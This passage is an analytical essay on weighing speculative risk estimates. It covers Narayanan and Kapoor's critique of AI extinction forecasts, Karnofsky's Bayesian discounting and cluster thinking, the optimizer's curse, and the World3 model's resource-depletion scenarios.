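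Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events they forecast are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before there is a 95% chance that F has the better score.

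Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. The calculation, leaving out constant factors, goes as follows.

- Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below the floor, and F and G differ only on those.
- On those events G does worse by about ε on the logarithmic score, or ε² on the Brier score.
- Averaged over all events, F's lead is therefore about ε² (0.0001) on the logarithmic score, or ε³ (0.000001) on the Brier score.
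- The luck in an average of N scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. It becomes smaller than F's lead when N is around 1/ε⁴, a hundred million, for the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶, a trillion, for the Brier score.

Nobody will ever make that many forecasts, so Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in practice we can't detect whether a forecaster habitually overestimates rare events. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Even if the first has a better overall score, that is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate.

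The totals are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores separately. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical wherever the true probability was above 1%, and the luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 shared questions would then be enough under either rule. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, and an evaluator who suspected G of overestimating rare events could check just those. G's forecasts imply that ten of the 1,000 events would happen, but only about five would. With effort, an evaluator can therefore detect overestimation of rare events in general. This does little to help evaluate forecasts of extinction, because nobody has a thousand settled questions about similar events.

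Underestimates, on the other hand, can ruin a forecaster's score. If she gives an event no chance at all and it happens, her logarithmic score is minus infinity and can never recover. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who are unsure will lean towards the high end of their range. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that the true chance is one in a million but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1%. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.1%, which is a thousand times the value she considers most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as a source of inflated estimates. But 0.1% is also the right figure for her to use in weighing expected losses, so it is not inflated for that purpose.

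### What they have argued since

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published a longer essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier technologies did, with people remaining in control. They repeat that AI risk has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. They call a risk speculative if its true probability might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. The risk of the asteroid YR4 hitting the Earth in 2032 was speculative, because astronomers put it at about 2% early in 2025 and better measurements then resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative, because more observation is unlikely to show whether it will happen. They class a catastrophe caused by unaligned AI as the most speculative risk they discuss.

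This definition sorts risks differently from the 2024 test. It classes the risk from YR4 as speculative, even though the 2% probability came from measurement and physics. Nuclear war is not classed as speculative, although estimates of its probability depend heavily on judgement. Calling AI catastrophe speculative is therefore not in itself a reason to leave it out of a ranking. The case for leaving it out still depends on the lack of a reference class and a theory.

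They want governments to prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They return to this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the writer Derek Thompson that deals mainly with people misusing AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. They do not rule out restrictions based on harm that has yet to occur, but they think such restrictions need a stronger justification, especially where a government could invest in resilience instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology or helping hospitals and power companies find flaws in their software.

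In a July 2026 talk at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs. He gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and said people should take it seriously. In September he responded to Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI systems were leading. He did not think they showed that an intelligence explosion was close, because handing tasks to AI is a long way from automating the whole research process. But he suggested that a fully closed loop, with no human involvement, was a better target for regulation than computing power or thresholds of harm.

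The proposal is consistent with Narayanan's scepticism about numbers, because a regulator could look for a closed loop without estimating the chance of extinction. But a rule against closed loops would still restrict companies because of a harm that nobody has seen. Such a rule would need a strong justification by the standard of the May essay, and Narayanan would have to supply it without relying on a probability.

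### Uncertainty in both directions

The most common reply is that the uncertainty also applies to claims that the risk is low, since these are estimates too. Commenters on the 2024 essay accepted that nobody could estimate the risk reliably, but asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI was unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. In the interview with Mounk, the AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan contrasted "real" existential risks, such as biological warfare, with the "made-up" risk from AI, which he equated with the risk of aliens landing tomorrow. He also needs to explain how he arrived at such a low estimate.

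In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts fast AI progress, also objects to any policy that treats a risk as absent because it is very uncertain. Its example is the economist Tyler Cowen's account of the debate over COVID-19 on 3 March 2020. One camp extrapolated the growth in cases and correctly expected a global pandemic. The other noted that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily outside China as inside it, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely.

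The project admits that it chose a warning that proved right and could have chosen a scare that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. The warning about COVID-19 also had better support than warnings of AI catastrophe do, because earlier pandemics provided a reference class and doctors were counting cases every day. The episode is a good reason not to demand too close a precedent, but it is little help in estimating a risk that has no precedent.

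The project also disputes the contrast with nuclear war. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. These estimates also depend on personal judgement, so excluding AI from a ranking for that reason would seem to exclude nuclear war too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a partial answer, since they never said that governments should do nothing. They asked for policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. One commenter wanted those policies to be worthwhile if the risk were high, too. Some policies cannot meet both conditions. The 2025 essay concedes that promoting open models would make society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. It recommends going ahead cautiously while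 preparing to change course. Because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, that choice makes sense only to someone who thinks the dangerous case fairly unlikely or expects a warning in time. Like the foundation's choice of minerals, the recommendation implies a probability that nobody has stated.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", with coin tosses at one end, car accidents and political crises in between, and extinction from AI beyond them. A difference of degree seems to call for giving weak estimates less weight rather than none. They could answer that some decisions need a cut-off even when the evidence varies continuously, as a criminal court must convict or acquit. That is a fair reason to set a threshold for coercive laws, but a poor reason to keep a risk off a list that a government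 uses to decide which dangers to study.

### Whether a forecast of collapse would pass

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote about AI, but their test applies equally to the claim that resource depletion will cause industrial society to collapse. Induction works only for the early part of that claim, because the recorded events are regional declines and price shocks, which fall well short of a collapse.

Deduction has the same problem. Oil depletion looks more like an asteroid than like AI in that the amount of oil in a field is a physical fact. But whether a shortage leads to collapse depends on how quickly people invent substitutes, what they will pay and how governments share out what is left. These are matters of technical progress and governance, the same unknowns that disqualify AI in the 2024 essay. A computer model of the world economy can express them as equations, but its builders still have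 to assume how people will respond.

Analysts can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, and then ask what deflection would achieve. Another commenter pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable in the ordinary course of making them useful. Resource depletion has no such baseline either. Mining companies look for new deposits and buyers switch materials because it pays them to, so a forecast that leaves out these responses describes a world that nobody expects.

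That leaves judgement, and the published figures for depletion, from Ord and from Pamlin and Armstrong, are also personal estimates of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor reject for AI. A government would find it as hard to justify rationing drivers' fuel to prevent the end of civilization as to justify banning open models to prevent extinction. It could far more easily justify rationing as a response to a shortage it had already measured.

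Forecasts of AI progress divide in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor approve of forecasting milestones, such as scores on realistic work tasks or effects on employment, because these events happen often enough for forecasters to build up a record. Forecasts of next decade's copper output and of how much office work AI will take over both pass this test. Forecasts of collapse through depletion or of extinction do not, so the test does not justify dropping AI catastrophe from a ranking for lack of a record while keeping collapse on it.

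## The view that speculative estimates count but must be discounted

A third group would keep weak estimates in the comparison but shrink them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing with donors who gave to whichever option they estimated would do the most good per dollar. Some of them held that charities working to prevent human extinction must rank highest, because the stakes were so large that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

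These donors admitted that their figures were rough, but saw no reason to discount them because they were as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought this was a mistake. He would rank a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars above one with three reviews averaging five, because three reviews are too little evidence that a restaurant is far better than most. The website BeerAdvocate used a formula that in effect gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, 3.66, and averaged them with the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88. Statisticians call this method shrinkage. It pulls estimates towards a prior expectation, and pulls noisier estimates more strongly.

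The philosopher Richard Chappell applied Karnofsky's argument to catastrophes on the day it appeared, in *Error-Adjusted Expected Value* (2011). He had long doubted that a guessed X% chance of a frightening new technology destroying the world should count the same as a well-established X% chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth within a century. He thought Karnofsky's analysis supported that doubt, because well-established estimates would count at nearly full weight, while highly uncertain ones would barely change what people already believed.

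### Deriving the discount

Suppose a donor's prior is that the true values of the available actions follow a normal distribution with variance s² and mean 0, where zero stands for the value of an average action. The donor's estimate of one action's value, X, is the true value v plus a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance e². Dario Amodei wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of each possible v, given the estimate, is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of getting the estimate X if v is the true value:

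exp(−v²/2s²) × exp(−(X − v)²/2e²)

This product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak v/s² = (X − v)/e², and solving for v gives

adjusted value = X · s²/(s² + e²)

The fraction of an estimate to keep is the share of the variation among estimates that comes from real differences between actions. If most of the variation comes from error, the discount removes most of the estimate.

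If s is 1, a measured estimate of 2 with an error of 0.5 becomes 2/1.25, or 1.6, and a speculative estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes 10/101, or about 0.1. The speculative estimate was five times the measured one before the discount and is about one-sixteenth of it afterward.

If the error is always as large as the claim, the adjusted value of a claim X is X/(1 + X²). This peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so a claim of 10 counts for about 0.1 and a claim of 100 for about 0.01. Karnofsky used this result against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises or threatens something enormous without evidence. He also used it to criticise donors who multiply a doubtful figure by some small percentage. Multiplying an estimate of 10,000 by a 0.01% chance that it is right gives 1, whereas the formula gives 0.0001.

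The result depends on how fast the error grows with the size of the claim. If the error stays at 10, every estimate shrinks to 1/101 of its size, and larger claims always count for more. If the error grows with the square root of the claim, the adjusted value keeps rising but never passes 1. Larger claims eventually count for less only if the error grows faster than that. A critic who wants to discount AI risk because the claimed stakes are high must therefore show that the errors are correspondingly large.

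### Heavier tails and wider priors

A normal prior has thin tails, so it gives extreme values almost no probability. With s at 1, a donor believes, before seeing any estimate, that the chance of an action's true value exceeding 10 is less than one in 10²³. In the comments on GiveWell's post, Toby Ord agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates, but he denied that a normal prior, on either an ordinary or a logarithmic scale, was right for Pascal's mugging.

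The Cauchy distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has far heavier tails. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Pérez, 2011) compares normal and Cauchy priors on a set of baseball statistics. Earlier statisticians had taken the batting averages of 18 players over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and shrunk them all towards the group's average of 0.265. This improved the predictions overall but did badly for Roberto Clemente, the best of the 18. He had started at 0.400, the method predicted 0.290 for the rest of the season, and he finished at 0.346. A normal prior moves every player the same proportion of the way to the average, while a Cauchy prior adjusts a player's results less the further they are from the average. But Clemente's raw average of 0.400 was too high by about as much as the shrunken estimate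 was too low.

Here is how the two priors change a few estimates, with s set to 1 and the Cauchy prior scaled so that its middle half spans the same range as the normal prior's.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value, normal prior | Adjusted value, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.0 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.64 |

If the prior has heavy tails, a large claim with a small error keeps nearly all its value. A claim with an error as large as itself still loses most of its value and stays well below the measured estimate of 2, so Karnofsky's discount still applies. But the stronger result, that larger claims count for less, no longer holds, because a claim of 100 counts for slightly more than a claim of 10.

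Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, replied that his argument had never depended on thin tails, and worked through an example with very heavy ones. He used medians because the means were unrealistically high, though he said the same qualitative points applied to means. Using medians weakens his reply, because a donor who maximises expected value needs the mean. A small chance of an enormous benefit can dominate the mean without moving the median.

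Choosing a prior with tails that are too thin can make estimates worse. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) study online experiments at Meta, where analysts use the same data to select a change and to measure its effect. In the 2026 version of the paper, they simulated heavy-tailed effects and shrank the estimates with a normal prior. In the most extreme case, the shrunken estimates were less accurate than the raw ones.

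The width of the prior matters as much as its shape. If s is 10 instead of 1, the speculative estimate of 10 with an error of 10 becomes 5 instead of 0.1. David Barry, a commenter on GiveWell's post, showed how this could explain a disagreement between GiveWell and its critics. He took a published figure of about $100 per life saved by treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, and assumed that it described a charity in the top 5%. If cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95% of charities, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If it varies by a factor of only ten, the figure is $260. Barry thought GiveWell believed in something like the wider range and its critics in something like the narrower one.

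A similar disagreement underlies arguments about AI. Someone who thinks a few actions could decide humanity's future has a wide prior and will discount speculative estimates very little, while someone who thinks nearly all actions have modest effects has a narrow prior and will discount them heavily. The formula can be used to work out the discount for each prior, but not to determine which prior is right.

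### From the value of an action to the probability of an event

Karnofsky's rule adjusts the estimated value of an action, whereas Chappell compared the probabilities of two events. The value of spending money on a risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how preventable it is and how much harm it would do, so lowering the estimate does not show which of the three was too high. A donor could put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and still think a particular grant nearly worthless, because nobody knows whether the research it funds will help.

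Karnofsky said in 2014 that he did not advocate applying the adjustment to probabilities, and that some readers had wrongly taken him to mean that uncertain probabilities should be treated as very low. He gave the example of a naive investor who makes 100 investments, several of which may bring enormous gains even though each has a negative expected value. Similarly, extreme outcomes can be quite likely even if no available action has an extreme expected value.

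A forecaster could still shrink a probability toward a prior, but she would need a prior for that kind of event, and the adjustment could raise the probability as well as lower it. Suppose she thinks new technologies typically have a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying civilization, and she gives that figure and a new guess about AI equal weight on a logarithmic scale. A guess of 1 in 100 would then fall to 1 in 1,000, while a guess of 1 in a million would rise to 1 in 100,000. Doubt about the model behind a very small probability also generally raises that probability. The starting figure of 1 in 10,000 has to come from a reference class, which critics of AI forecasts say is missing.

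A speculative estimate can also be discounted twice. Shrinking a forecaster's 1% may be sensible if it is her first guess, but if she has already allowed for the weakness of her evidence, the figure includes the discount. A reader of Chappell's post suggested giving speculative risks a wide range of credences instead of a single one. That would show the uncertainty, but a donor would still need a rule for acting on a range.

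The discount also applies to forecasts of collapse through depletion. Suppose an analyst multiplies one measured input by two guessed probabilities, one that a shortage leads to catastrophe and one that humanity fails to recover. Suppose also that the input could be wrong by 0.1 powers of ten and each guess by a full power of ten. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the total error is the square root of 2.01, or about 1.42 powers of ten. Measuring the input perfectly would reduce it only to 1.41. Good oil statistics therefore barely reduce the discount on a forecast of collapse, though they would help a great deal with a forecast of next year's output.

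### The optimizer's curse

Discounting matters most when someone compares many options and picks the one with the highest estimate, because they have probably overestimated that option's value. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that much. Anyone who surveys dozens of feared catastrophes and funds work on the one with the highest estimate faces the same problem.

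The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that people may choose well and merely expect too much from their choices. Shrinking equally reliable estimates by the same proportion does leave their order unchanged, but the order can be wrong when reliability varies.

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated such a case with 30 charities, whose true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" charities and 200 for the other 15, which were "speculative". The charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Always choosing the grounded charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest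 estimate overall. The discount formula multiplies grounded estimates by 0.8 and speculative ones by 0.2, and ranking the charities by these adjusted figures gave the best results.

But titotal assumed that the true effects of both kinds of charity were equally spread out. If the speculative charities' true effects had a standard deviation of 400 instead of 100, their estimates would also be multiplied by 0.8 and would need no extra discount. People who put AI risk first could argue that their case is like this, because work on it might achieve nothing or might save everyone. The simulation shows what follows if they are wrong about the spread, but it doesn't test whether they are wrong.

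In Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former GiveWell analyst objects that the Bayesian remedy needs a reliable prior. An organisation can form one if it has plenty of records of what it expected from its projects and what they achieved. Nobody has such records for a new kind of danger, so the prior is another guess. As an illustration, the analyst tries to estimate the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain within his lifetime. He starts with 1 in 10,000, changes it to 1 in 100, then compromises on 1 in 1,000. He sees no reason to think that putting such numbers into Bayes' rule makes a decision more reliable.

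Karnofsky had conceded part of this in 2011. He thought people could rarely write down a sensible prior and did better relying on intuition from many kinds of experience. The analyst replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and do the calculation, and that Karnofsky's method is ordinary good judgement described in mathematical terms.

Karnofsky's 2014 paper contains a partial answer. If an estimate is so uncertain that it carries almost no information, combining it with any moderately informative prior gives a result close to the prior. A donor can then conclude that the action is probably not extraordinarily good, without knowing how much good an average action does. This reasoning helps less when the evidence is weak but real, as it now is for parts of the case about AI, because the size of the discount then depends on a prior that nobody can measure.

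The correction is hard to apply, even for GiveWell. Its *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* reports that, soon after the 2011 post, staff found serious errors in a leading set of estimates of how much good aid programmes do per dollar, which supports Karnofsky's view that such errors can be large. Yet titotal reports that GiveWell relies on close scrutiny rather than an explicit correction for the optimizer's curse, because it cannot estimate the necessary quantities well. GiveWell does multiply the estimated benefit of treating children for parasitic worms by 0.13, because the evidence for higher incomes later in life comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. That figure is also a judgement, but it concerns a study that other researchers could try to repeat.

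### Cluster thinking

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes cluster thinking as a way to limit the influence of weak estimates without calculating a discount for each. Someone using sequence thinking builds one model of a decision, puts a best guess on every step and accepts whatever follows. Someone using cluster thinking looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and weights each by its robustness, by which Karnofsky means roughly how likely its conclusion is to survive more information and thought.

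He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards colonising space. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for space research by 95% for uncertainty, then by large amounts again for weak management, expert doubt and a poor record among similar charities. If the original estimate was large enough, space research still comes out ahead. A cluster thinker counts that result in favour of space research but gives it little weight because the estimate is so uncertain. The other perspectives favour vaccination, so the cluster thinker chooses it. In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another has no more influence than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better.

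Karnofsky would limit the weight given to such estimates because a single missing or badly estimated step can ruin a long calculation. He compares someone relying on one to a drunk who has just reasoned his way to jumping from a height. The drunk should not trust his own correction for being drunk either, and is safer with a fixed limit on how far the argument can move him. Karnofsky accepts that this limit also holds back arguments that are both strange and correct, and he recommends sequence thinking for generating new ideas and cluster thinking for the final choice.

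He gave examples of ideas he had resisted too strongly. One was the view among people concerned with the long-term future about which global catastrophic risks were most worrying. He first thought it was a naive chain of logic, but later decided that its supporters had researched it more thoroughly than he had realised. He therefore recommends investigating the weak steps of a discounted argument further, since claiming even higher stakes would make no difference.

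By 2014 Karnofsky was not using the discount to dismiss AI risk or other extinction threats, and he wrote that he had long considered reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. He added that his comments on uncertainty could not by themselves decide where anyone should give. He endorsed taking precautions against the most threatening risks imaginable, even without a precise estimate of their value. He also thought donors could be justified in supporting a project with a very small chance of success if they had studied the people and issues closely enough to reduce their uncertainty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, read the paper and asked him to add that it believed it was working on a high-probability risk. Even if the risk is that probable, a donor would still have to discount a rough estimate of how much the institute's work reduces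 it.

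## The view that resource depletion is the better-founded warning

People who take depletion more seriously than AI argue that even the later steps of their forecast are more than guesses. The Earth contains a fixed amount of oil and copper, companies and governments record how much people use, and use has grown for most of the industrial era. That growth must eventually end, and the physics of mining poorer and deeper deposits suggests that the end will be costly. This forecast doesn't depend on a new invention, whereas an intelligence explosion requires machines that nobody has yet built. In their view, it is more speculative to expect future technology to solve the problem.

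*The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) is the best-known version of this case. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, industrialists and officials. They concluded that if population, industry, pollution, food production and resource depletion kept to their existing trends, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity.

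### How long a stock lasts when use keeps growing

In 1970 the world had known reserves of about 775 million tonnes of chromium and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year. At that rate the reserves would last about 420 years, a figure Meadows and colleagues called the static index. But chromium use was growing by 2.6% a year, so they calculated a second index that allowed for growth.

Let s be the static index and r the growth rate. If use grows continuously, the total used after T years, counted in multiples of the first year's use, is (e^(rT) − 1)/r. The reserve runs out when that total reaches s, which gives

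T = ln(rs + 1)/r

For chromium this is 95 years, or 154 years with five times the reserve. Meadows and colleagues made the same calculation for 19 materials, including these six.

| Material | Growth in use per year | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, five times the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 4.1% | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Copper | 4.6% | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 3.9% | 31 | 20 | 50 |
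| Iron | 1.8% | 240 | 93 | 173 |
| Chromium | 2.6% | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 4.1% | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Because of the logarithm, making a stock k times larger adds at most ln(k)/r years to its life. For chromium, a fivefold increase adds at most 62 years, and a thousandfold increase adds at most 266. The logarithm limits the gain less for materials that were already close to running out. Five times as much gold, for example, would have lasted about three times as long.

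Recycling has a limit too. Even if people recovered every tonne of chromium from 1970 onwards, demand would exceed supply after 235 years, because by then one year's use would roughly equal the whole original reserve.

All these figures depend on growth continuing. If chromium use had grown by 1.3% a year instead of 2.6%, the original reserve would have lasted 144 years, nearly as long as five times that reserve would last at the faster rate. Meadows and colleagues knew that growth would respond to scarcity, so they also simulated a market for a metal like chromium. Mining technology keeps the price low at first, but then costs rise faster than technology can reduce them, and buyers use less or switch to other metals. Mining practically stops after 125 years, with about 5% of the metal still in the ground. Doubling the reserve postpones that by 20 years.

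The end of chromium mining in this simulation need not be a disaster, because buyers have moved to other materials by then. Use of a fixed stock cannot grow forever, but arithmetic alone doesn't show whether growth ends through substitution or collapse. Meadows and colleagues needed a model of the whole economy to work that out.

### World3

World3 is a computer simulation developed from a prototype by the MIT engineer Jay Forrester. It tracks population, capital (such as factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect these quantities, and at each step the computer calculates their next values from the current ones.

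Two reinforcing loops drive growth. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building more factories. Other loops limit growth. If population grows faster than food, food per person falls and the death rate rises. Industry and farming create pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests.

In the loop that matters most for depletion, industry uses up resources, and as the stock shrinks, more capital has to go into extracting what is left. A simplified version of the equations shows how this can turn growth into decline. Let i be the share of output that goes into new capital, f the share of capital tied up in extraction, v the capital needed to produce one unit of output a year, and L the number of years that capital lasts. Then

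growth rate of capital = i(1 − f)/v − 1/L

Suppose that i is 30%, v is 3 and L is 15 years (invented numbers). If extraction uses no capital, the capital stock grows by 3.3% a year. Growth stops when extraction uses a third of the stock. When it uses half, the stock shrinks by 1.7% a year, even though the other half is still making other things.

Delays make the system overshoot its limits instead of settling at them. Meadows and colleagues noted that some pollutants take up to 20 years to cause visible illness, and that a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement level. If releases of a pollutant double every 20 years and the harm takes 20 years to appear, releases will be twice the dangerous level by the time anyone notices. The same delay would matter much less if releases grew slowly, which is why Meadows and colleagues blamed growth more than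 any particular shortage.

#### The standard run

Meadows and colleagues assumed in their "standard run" that people's values and the workings of the world economy would not change much from the previous hundred years. They gave the model enough resources to last 250 years at 1970 rates of use.

1. From 1900 to 1970 population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion, and industrial output, food and services per person grow exponentially. About 95% of the resources that existed in 1900 remain.
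2. Industry keeps growing and depletes the stock much faster. Resource prices rise, and extraction takes more and more capital.
3. Investment can no longer replace worn-out equipment, so industry shrinks. Farming and health care shrink with it because they depend on fertiliser, fuel and machinery.
4. Population goes on rising for a time because so many people are young. Then shortages of food and health care push up the death rate, and population falls.

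The book's graphs deliberately had no vertical scales. A 1974 technical report by the team gave dates for a similar run, with industrial output and food per person peaking in 2015 and population peaking at seven billion in 2030. Actual world population passed eight billion in 2022.

Next, Meadows and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by adding technologies.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
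|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, with recycling that cuts new material per unit of output to a quarter | Pollution |
| As above, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| As above, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| Recycling and pollution control as above, with perfect birth control but no extra yields | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
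| All of these together | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution at once |

This table is the best evidence against the idea that finding more oil or copper solves the problem. But the result depends on how the model represents technology. It cuts pollution per unit of output fourfold only once, so the benefit is gone when output has grown fourfold. The economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker told the US Congress in 1973 that this biased the results, because population, capital and pollution could grow exponentially while the technologies improved in steps, if at all. If pollution per unit of output fell every year as fast as output rose, total pollution would never increase. Nobody can tell from the 1972 runs how long such improvement could continue, because that depends on chemistry and engineering that World3 leaves out.

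### What the authors claimed

Meadows and colleagues wrote that none of their graphs was a prediction. They compared themselves to someone who throws a ball into the air and knows it will come down, but not when or where. They thought the feedback loops in their model determined whether the system grew, levelled off or collapsed, and that more accurate numbers would mainly change the timing.

Even so, they said that growth would certainly stop within a century without a major change to the system, and they called collapse the most probable outcome. They also thought they had chosen optimistic figures when in doubt, and they left out wars and epidemics.

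World3's builders said the model was valid only up to the point on each graph where growth ends and collapse begins. They had assumed that people would go on choosing goods, food and family size as they had during centuries of growth, but they expected those habits to change greatly once incomes began to fall. World3 is therefore evidence that growth could pass its limits, but its builders did not offer it as evidence about how many people would die afterwards.

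### Comparisons with data

Researchers can now check the early part of the runs against fifty years of data. In 2008 the physicist Graham Turner, of Australia's national research agency CSIRO, compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted best. Herrington (2022) recalls that this worried her because the standard run, which followed historical averages, ended in collapse. In 2020 she decided to repeat the comparison with newer data and a later version of World3.

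In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared four scenarios with data on population, births, deaths, industrial output, food, services, nonrenewable resources, pollution, human welfare and ecological footprint. The scenarios were the standard run, a run with twice the resources, a "comprehensive technology" run with much faster technical progress, and a "stabilized world" run in which people also choose to limit growth. The double-resources and comprehensive technology runs fitted the data best, and the stabilized world run fitted worst. Growth stops in both of the best-fitting runs within about a decade of her study. Pollution causes a collapse in the double-resources run, but there is no collapse in the comprehensive technology run.

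Herrington reported that the differences in fit were rarely big and sometimes insignificant, although news reports and internet discussions have often treated her results as confirmation that collapse is coming. The scenarios follow similar paths while growth continues and separate mainly after it stops, so data from the growth years provide little evidence for one over another. If someone gives the two best-fitting scenarios equal credence, and the data are 1.2 times as likely under the one that collapses, their credence in that scenario should rise only from 50% to about 55%.

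A commenter on *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed*, a 2025 question on LessWrong, found other weaknesses. Herrington scored each scenario by its average distance from the data, weighting every series equally, so education spending counted as much as carbon dioxide. None of the scenarios allowed people to replace nonrenewable resources with renewable ones. The commenter thought this omission was reasonable in 1972 but indefensible in the 2020s.

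The data are also weakest for nonrenewable resources and persistent pollution, the two quantities that cause the collapse in World3's standard run and in its run with twice the resources. Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Global Systems Today*, fitted the model to the years 1995 to 2012 and noted that nobody can easily check either quantity against available data. World3 combines oil, copper and every other mineral into one stock, and lead, pesticides and radioactive waste into one pollutant. Statisticians do measure oil output and copper prices every year, as depletion forecasters say, but no statistical agency measures the combined stock on which the World3 result depends.

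In *Recalibration of limits to growth*, Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024) repeatedly adjusted the model's inputs to make its output match the data up to 2022 as closely as possible. The largest changes were to how long industrial capital lasts, how long pollution takes to have an effect, and how long it takes to develop land for cities and industry. The new run still overshoots and collapses in the coming decade, but most of the peaks are higher and a few years later than in the standard run.

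This is a harder test than Herrington's, since the recalibration could have failed to match the record or produced a run without a collapse. But Nebel and colleagues kept the model's equations, and Meadows and colleagues had already found that changing the numbers rarely changed the pattern. The result therefore does little to answer critics who think the equations leave out substitution and steady technical progress. The forecast can still be checked, because this version of World3 will have been wrong if industrial output is growing strongly in the late 2030s.

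A later post on the Seneca Effect blog, *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, disputes the recalibration because the COVID-19 slump may have distorted the economic data for 2020 to 2022. Its author adjusted one input so that industrial output would follow car sales. Car sales can fall for many reasons while the rest of industry grows, so his result is much less reliable than the one he criticises.

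### Water, soil and planetary boundaries

Groundwater and soil differ from minerals because nature replaces them. Mining copper more slowly makes a deposit last longer, but the deposit still shrinks every year. If an aquifer holds enough water for 100 years of pumping at the present rate, and refills half as fast as farmers pump it, it will be empty in 200 years. If the farmers halve their pumping, the water level will stop falling. A renewable stock can therefore support steady use indefinitely, which no mineral deposit can do without perfect recycling.

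Overuse is dangerous because it may also damage a resource's capacity to recover. Meadows and colleagues gave the example of deer without predators, which overgraze their range and cause erosion, so that the land supports fewer deer than before. In World3, intensive farming erodes land similarly.

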